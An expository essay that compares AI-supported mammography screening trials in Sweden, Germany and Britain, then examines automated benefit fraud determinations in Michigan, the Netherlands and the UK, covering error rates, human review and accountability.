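Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the procedure in Norway. The two radiologists work independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or three radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or extra X-ray views. If something still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy, a tissue sample that shows whether it is cancer. Of every 1,000 women screened in 2024, 72 had their images discussed at a meeting, 32 were recalled and about six had cancer.

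Either reader can flag a mammogram, but those at the meeting must then agree before the clinic recalls the woman. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so the second reading is an obvious task to give to software.

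Rules for double reading vary by place. German readers don't see each other's verdicts, but in the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader can see the first reader's. British services call the consensus meeting arbitration. Some hold it only when the readers disagree, and others hold it whenever either reader wants a recall.

### Counting cancers that surface later

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screen is due. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, and researchers can match them to the earlier mammograms. By this measure, double reading misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, reports that the national programme detects 70% to 72% of cancers.

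Accuracy figures look much better when they leave out cancers diagnosed later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 91% for the cancers that the programme had found at that screen, and 54% for all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screen. The 91% reflects verification bias, because women who were not recalled had no further tests at the time.

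The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed, 41% had left no visible sign, and the rest had left faint or ambiguous signs. The count can also leave out slow-growing cancers that readers missed, because these may cause no symptoms before the next screen.

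### Sweden: AI decides how many radiologists look

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the program never cleared anyone by itself. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but switched on the marks only after first reading the images without them.

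Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women early to check that the method was safe. In the AI group, cancers were distributed as follows:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers found. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist reading only examinations scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours, which is an extreme case of the rare-target problem. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer.

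*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection for the whole trial. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) without it. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, 61,248 instead of 109,692. The trial tested the AI's scores, marks and sorting together, so it cannot show which of them raised detection.

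The main question was whether screening would miss more cancers if the human reading were halved. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93.

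The trial does not establish that reduction. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in view of the work saved. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI method met this criterion. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference, and even with an 18% increase, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

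Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at the screen, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at the screen. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

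Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest is presumably because women in the control group had similar cancers that nobody had found yet, some of which might never have caused harm.

The radiologists used their own judgment on the examinations the program flagged. It labelled the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. In the early analysis, they recalled only 189 of 490, of whom 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias, since the false-positive rate did not change. That is good evidence about false alarms, but radiologists might also have become less careful when the score was low. The only check on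 that is the number of interval cancers, which does not rule out a modest effect.

### Germany: AI questions a reader who clears a suspicious image

Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. A program called Vara tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist cleared one of these, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

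The AI group had 260,739 women, and the program judged 3,959 of their examinations suspicious enough for the safety net. Radiologists had cleared 2,233 of these examinations and therefore saw an alert. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The results do not show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up.

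The normal tag could make readers less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still recalled 1,905 women with normal tags in the AI group, 20 of whom had cancer. If the program had cleared all these women on its own, it would have avoided 1,885 false alarms but missed the 20 cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls went from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. These estimates depend on a large statistical correction because the control group contained a larger share of suspicious examinations. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the examinations tagged as normal in it, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer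 lacked some useful features for difficult cases, such as zooming in on all four images at once.

The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis, weighting the data to make the two groups similar in which radiologists read the examinations and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Before the correction, cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. In the raw data, then, more women were recalled with AI, and a slightly smaller share of them had cancer. The correction seems reasonable, and the gain in detection remained in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

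### Britain: AI replaces the second reader

Kelly and colleagues tested whether Google's system could serve as the second reader in the National Health Service (NHS). They ran it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, and compared its decisions with those of the first human reader. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. It flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but marked the exact site in only 58% of those cases.

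The system passed a non-inferiority test on specificity with a generous margin of five percentage points. The first reader's false-positive rate was 4.8%, so a system could have produced nearly twice as many false alarms and still passed. The system's actual rate was 5.7%, about a fifth higher than the first reader's.

The researchers then connected the system to 12 live screening sites in London, where it read 9,266 examinations without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds on older images, and at first it flagged far too many women. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services that ran the sites, compared with 3.8% for the first reader, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%. After reviewing the first weeks of data, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The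 system then met this target at one service, where the rates were 6.7% and 4.7%, but not at the other, where they were 10% and 4.7%.

The system still ranked suspicious breasts above healthy ones about as well as before, so the problem was mainly the threshold. Kelly and colleagues point to changes during the eight years between the two sets of images. Hospitals had bought newer X-ray machines, and in the stored images the system had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed.

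An excessive recall rate shows up within weeks. If the threshold had drifted the other way, the recall rate would have fallen, which could have looked like an improvement. The resulting interval cancers might have taken up to three years to appear.

The software does not assess every examination. Google's system could not process about 9% of them, for example because the woman had implants. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error kept the images of 29% of women from the AI. A programme that replaces its second reader with software therefore needs to detect missed examinations and send them to another person.

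### What arbitration did with the AI's recalls

A more sensitive second reader helps only if the arbitration panel accepts what it finds. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using Google's system and the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. Twenty-two NHS readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases, some with two human opinions and others with one human opinion and the AI's.

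Arbitration removed almost all of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Final overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, and final specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%.

The panels overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. In 13 of these cases, the programme had originally found the cancer at that screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen. The panels also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls (74%).

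The AI's reported sensitivity implies that it flagged about 105 women whose cancers appeared later. The panels overruled it on 80 of them (about 76%), which is about as often as they overruled its false alarms. When it flagged cancers that the original readers had found, the panels overruled it only about 4% of the time. The panels seem to have missed much the same kinds of cancer as the original readers, as would be expected if their errors were dependent.

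Some of these rejections were reasonable. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, but the panels could see that a suspicious area had not changed for years. Most readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the panel how confident the AI is about each mark and telling readers later which of its recalls were right.

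The AI also created more work for the panels. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

However, Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres, and that replacing one reader with AI would save 3.3 years of full-time work annually across the country. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take about 4.6 years of work, more than the time saved.

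### What a recall is worth

The MASAI figures can go straight into the earlier formula for positive predictive value, here the chance that a recalled woman has cancer. With AI, the base rate was 420 cancers among 53,043 women, or 0.79%, the sensitivity was 80.5% and the false-positive rate was 1.47%:

positive predictive value = (0.0079 × 0.805) / (0.0079 × 0.805 + 0.9921 × 0.0147) ≈ 30%

Dividing the 338 cancers found by the 1,110 recalls gives the same answer. Without AI, 262 cancers from 1,027 recalls give 25.5%. The three studies compare as follows, with corrected figures for PRAIM and results after arbitration for the NHS:

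| Study | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers per 1,000 women | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, with AI | 20.9 | 6.4 | 30.5% |
| MASAI, without AI | 19.4 | 5.0 | 25.5% |
| PRAIM, with AI | 37.4 | 6.7 | 17.9% |
| PRAIM, without AI | 38.3 | 5.7 | 14.9% |
| NHS, with AI | 39 | 7.8 | 20.0% |
| NHS, without AI | 42 | 7.6 | 18.0% |

Positive predictive value was higher with AI in all three studies, but it varied more between countries than between screening with and without AI. Swedish radiologists recall about half as many women as German or British ones, so more of their recalls are correct. The NHS figures count a recall as correct if doctors diagnosed cancer within the next 39 months, which makes them somewhat higher than if they counted only cancers confirmed at the recall itself.

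The average also combines groups of women with very different rates of cancer. In the early MASAI analysis, half of the recalled women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with 36 of the 440 (8%) with lower scores. About a quarter of the 440 had reported symptoms such as a lump, which can justify a recall even when the images look harmless.

### Overdiagnosis, deaths and the readers' skill

None of the three studies measured deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers should save lives if doctors treat dangerous ones earlier, but some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Counts of interval cancers can't be used to measure overdiagnosis, because they don't include harmless cancers that nobody finds.

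In PRAIM, more than half of the increase in cancer detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2, and that rise could have been due to chance.

The MASAI results are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not rise. But 33 of the 53 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screens will be a better test, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screen. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that researchers still need to study future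 screening rounds.

The trial also provides little evidence about what happens to radiologists who use AI for years. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the program and perhaps came to trust it more. More trust could later lead them to overlook its mistakes, and Dratsch's experiment with wrong suggestions showed that this can happen to experienced radiologists too. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they kept practising without AI, but they would lose that practice in a programme that used AI for every woman.

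It is also unclear how far the Swedish result applies elsewhere, because all 16 radiologists worked at one unit, most of them were experienced, and the trial used one make of X-ray machine and one version of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combined MASAI with two other prospective studies and estimated a 13% increase in detection, with an uncertainty range from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The review advises against using the figure because the studies addressed different questions. A larger trial under way in Britain will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace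 the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

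## Benefit fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

In two benefit systems of the 2010s, a flag could become a debt of tens of thousands of dollars or euros without any check comparable to those in breast screening, where a woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer. Michigan's unemployment agency found fraud in more than 60,000 cases between 2013 and 2015 and later reversed most of those findings. The Dutch tax administration demanded that tens of thousands of families repay childcare benefits, though many had made small mistakes or none.

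### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency supplied, and did not learn from data. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit by five former claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan traced the process step by step.

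MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages employers reported every quarter. The agency asked employers to break the total down by week. If an employer did not, the software spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, and so to have hidden eight weeks of wages.

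The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received an email that asked them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address, and MiDAS kept writing to addresses even after earlier letters had been returned. Because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, some of these people had stopped receiving benefits long before and had little reason to check for messages.

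Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found by default that they had intentionally committed fraud. Claimants who answered and denied giving false information on purpose still received a fraud finding if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits.

For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, with interest of 1% a month. One plaintiff who had not answered received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to protest, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline. If they did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

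A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants fail to reply more often than honest ones. If old addresses and vague emails make both groups equally likely not to reply, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the original mismatch. Some people did neglect their messages, but that is not a sign of fraud either when the agency no longer pays them. In the case of the plaintiff with the $28,380 penalty, court records show that someone opened her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted deleting notifications.

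Michigan's unemployment agency could take a claimant's money even after a timely protest. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described how Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 within the deadline. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before reviewing his evidence. Three months later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

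### Where the 93% and the 44% come from

The two error rates often cited together for MiDAS, 93% for the computer and 44% for cases with some human involvement, come from different reviews. In the first, the agency re-examined 22,427 findings and reversed 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had made these findings. The 44% comes from the final review, which the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency published an interim count in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

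| Review | Who made the findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. If the 40,195 cases include all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the remainder. Across both groups, it reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to figures that MIRS News Service reported.

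These percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they correspond to one minus the positive predictive value. They are not false-positive rates, which would require a count of all honest claimants whose records MiDAS searched. The review did not cover frauds the software had missed, and it left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already settled through appeals.

A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that most people in the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. That explanation supports the overpayment demands but not the penalties, which depended on intent, and MiDAS had no way of assessing intent.

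### What the investigators added

The review upheld 56% of the findings that involved an investigator, compared with 15% of those the computer made alone. If the investigators started with cases as weak as the computer's and kept every sound one, the odds formula implies that they cleared about 86% of the unsound ones. At the other extreme, they may have cleared nobody and received stronger cases.

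The review can't distinguish between these possibilities because it covered only people whom the agency had penalised. The 22,589 exclude claimants whom investigators cleared, although clearing people is the main purpose of such a check.

The two groups probably differed a great deal. The US Department of Labor found that most of the misrepresentation cases it examined were decided automatically after a questionnaire was not returned. The state's reviewers later overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply, regardless of what the claimant had done. If such findings were more common in the computer-only group, part of the gap between 85% and 44% reflects that policy and is weak evidence of the quality of the investigators' judgment.

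The interim count shows more clearly what went wrong after staff became involved. In 72% of the reversals, the finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. These reversals make up about a third of all the staff cases reviewed by then, and reversals for all other reasons make up 13%. The investigators used the same misleading wage figures as the software, so their errors depended on the software's even if they considered each file carefully. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not, so some of the claimants may have worked while claiming. In another 15% of reversals, staff had reached the claimant and obtained new information, which an earlier phone call might also have produced.

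It is unclear which findings people made and which the software made. Staff could decide a case by applying the same logic trees as the software, including the rule about missing replies. In court, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic by the plaintiffs' definition, but its final review classed 64% of cases as resolved by computer. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

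The individual files are just as confusing. In one case, an employee typed a claimant's old answers into MiDAS, and the software closed the case about four hours later. An agency witness testified that she saw no sign of automatic decision-making. In a companion ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the District Court judge noted that MiDAS had taken the final steps in another case within seconds, outside office hours. The agency's witness had attributed the finding in that case to an examiner.

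CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. This would have given them a practical reason to agree, in addition to any automation bias they already had. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered the penalty too harsh. That reluctance was probably a useful safeguard in a system with so many false findings.

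### Who could have stopped MiDAS

In a further ruling in March 2021, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge examined the managers' roles. The three district court rulings show how each participant could treat the decision as someone else's.

| Who | What they could have done | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| CSG, consultant | Advised against averaging wages, which it recommended | The agency's authority over policy |
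| Fast Enterprises, developer | Objected to the rules it coded | The agency's logic trees |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | Checked whether the forms and averaging were lawful | The legal department, and the director's final say |
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, director from April 2014 | Ended automatic findings sooner | A system already in use, and staff's reading of federal rules |
| Collections staff | Questioned a debt before seizing money | The earlier finding, which they had no power to suspend |
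| Bankruptcy unit | Checked a finding before the state opposed cancelling the debt | The earlier finding, and the attorney general's lawyers |
| Appeal judges | Overturned findings | Claimants protesting in time |

Geskey testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that the agency had ignored him, though it is unclear which director received his advice. When people called the collections unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call another number. The bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents in them.

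Appeals corrected some mistakes. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. But they resolved only about 7% of the MiDAS fraud cases, so the most independent check in the process covered few of the system's fraud cases.

Moffett-Massey said in her defence that nobody had used automatic findings before and that staff had searched the federal manuals and found no ban. She had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the Department of Labor concluded that the practice had violated federal law.

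The courts held no individual liable. The district judge dismissed the claims against the managers of collections and bankruptcy but allowed those against Geskey and Moffett-Massey to continue. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that both had immunity, because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like these were inadequate. The court did not decide whether these notices and appeals were inadequate. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the contractors settled in January 2024. The state had moved Moffett-Massey out of the director's post in January 2017.

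Michigan announced $20.8 million in refunds after the final review, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could also sue the state for damages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a $20 million settlement followed, shared by about 3,000 people. That is a small fraction of those whose fraud findings the agency reversed. Claimants had to sue within six months of first losing money, so the State of Michigan's 2023 settlement terms covered only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

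Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies a computer identified. The agency replaced MiDAS on 9 November 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). A separate $55 million fund is for people the agency demanded money from before it had dealt with their protests (*What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024).

### How the Dutch benefits office chose whom to check

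The Dutch tax administration's benefits office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International examined the model in 2021 and reported that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored high.

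The experiments described earlier give some support for having reviewers judge a case without seeing the model's answer. The Dutch system hid the reasons for the answer instead of the answer itself. Reviewers knew the model had flagged a file, because that was why they had it, but they could not check whether the flag was justified. They had to look for anything that might be wrong, and most files covering a year of childcare probably contain some apparent problem.

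One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The benefits office said it needed nationality to check whether people were lawfully resident, a condition for the benefit. The Dutch Data Protection Authority rejected this explanation in 2020 and found the practice unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who did not know the reason for a score could not have noticed that nationality had contributed to it.

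Many of the best-known victims came under suspicion without any involvement of the model. After a widely publicised benefit fraud in 2013, the tax administration set up teams to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries. In 2014 the office suspected an agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to its clients as a group, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families and in 2017 called it disproportionately harsh. In 2019 a government advisory committee found that the office had acted with "institutional bias".

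### Full repayment and the courts that upheld it

Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. The benefits office held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no benefit for the year. If a family received €10,000 towards costs of €12,000 but had receipts for only €1,500 of its own €2,000, the office would demand back the full €10,000, although the gap was €500. It also denied standard repayment plans to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

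Many Dutch parents challenged these demands in court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, and district judges generally followed it to keep the law uniform. The office and its ministers could then cite the rulings as proof that the law left them no choice. In October 2019, with the statute unchanged, the Council changed its position and held that the office could award a partial benefit and reduce what it recovered. In its own review two years later, the Council admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

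An appeal gave almost no protection to someone with a small gap in their receipts, however carefully the judge read the file, because judges applied the same rule as the office. A mistake in the rule therefore went uncorrected at every stage.

The harms had different causes. The model subjected some families to scrutiny in a discriminatory way. The group investigations subjected others to it, often after stopping their payments. The repayment rule made the consequences ruinous for both sets of families, and would have done so even if the office had picked files at random. With proportionate recovery, a family wrongly selected by the model would still have faced an intrusive check, but the parents in the example would have owed a few hundred euros. Compensation figures do not show how many families each route harmed, because the criteria concern biased treatment, excessive harshness and the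 label of intent or gross negligence, not how the office selected the family.

### Responsibility and redress in the Netherlands

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, each of which had found a reason to let the practice continue.

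| Who | What they could have done | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Cleared files that the model had wrongly selected | A score without reasons, and the strict rule |
| Managers of the benefits office | Checked families individually and recovered less | Court rulings in the office's favour |
| Ministers | Changed the policy or proposed a new law | Officials' accounts and the same rulings |
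| Parliament | Softened the law it had passed | Ministers' assurances |
| District courts | Ruled that full repayment was disproportionate | The Council of State's case law |
| Council of State | Allowed partial recovery before 2019 | Its strict reading of the statute |

At least one official at the benefits office tried to stop its treatment of the Eindhoven families. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress.

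Responsibility in the Dutch case was mainly political. The state secretary for finance resigned in December 2019 and the whole cabinet in January 2021, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to lead the next cabinet. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority, also a state body, fined the administration €2.75 million.

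Redress is still incomplete in late 2026. The government had finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases by the start of the year, according to its progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), but many parents are waiting for additional damages. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 for everyone entitled to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026). The ministry's own online route can make an offer within a month, a third of the time, but four out of five parents choose the foundation.

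Compensation also required screening, which appears to have produced many false positives. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people close to the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, and the ministry will not reclaim the money. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. A lenient test was understandable after the state had spent years demanding proof of every euro, but the extra cases delayed help for people it had actually wronged.

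Some families also lost custody of their children while they were in debt. The government had promised to reassess the files of all the children removed from their homes, but EenVandaag reported in *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) that the government will not do so for now.

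## The UK Child Benefit checks based on travel records

Neither Michigan nor the Netherlands ran its pipeline both with and without a particular check, so it is hard to say how much any one check contributed. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), came closer. In 2024 it used flight records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, and staff looked for evidence of a job in Britain before stopping anyone's payments. In 2025 HMRC repeated the exercise on a much larger scale without that early check. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, about 60% of whom were entitled to the money.

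This was a kind of natural experiment, but an imperfect one because HMRC changed other things at the same time. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

### From a flight record to a suspended payment

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which averages roughly £1,900 a year per family. Claimants must normally live in the UK. After the first claim, a family may hear nothing from HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving the money for years.

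In the pilot, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, which compared them with airline passenger records. The Home Office returned a list of claimants who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff removed from the list people who had died or no longer received the benefit. They then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and removed anyone who seemed to have kept a job in Britain.

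HMRC suspended payments to the remaining claimants and wrote to ask for evidence that they lived in the UK. A caseworker reviewed each reply and decided whether to restore the benefit or end it. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, although they could ask for a reconsideration and then appeal.

The first stage was data matching, which compared two sets of records by a fixed rule. It used no machine learning and gave claimants no risk score, but it was still an automated filter because it sorted every record without human judgment and determined which families staff would investigate. HMRC told the auditors that staff suspended each payment manually. In the 2025 rollout, however, staff had little evidence at that point except the flight record, so the human step added almost no independent evidence.

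The pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, of whom the Home Office flagged 4,262. HMRC eventually judged 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,938 eligible, and removed the other 79 in its initial checks. The match therefore wrongly flagged only about 1% of eligible claimants, but so few families had moved abroad that nearly half the flags were wrong. Its sensitivity is unknown, because HMRC did not investigate the claimants the Home Office had not flagged.

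### Faults in the flight records

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who never board. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them about the trip two years later. Another claimant missed a flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

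The match also missed some return journeys because it used only flights. Someone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to have stayed abroad. Families in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, which leaves no record of their return to the UK. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told MPs that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants investigated in the rollout, or 90%, were eligible.

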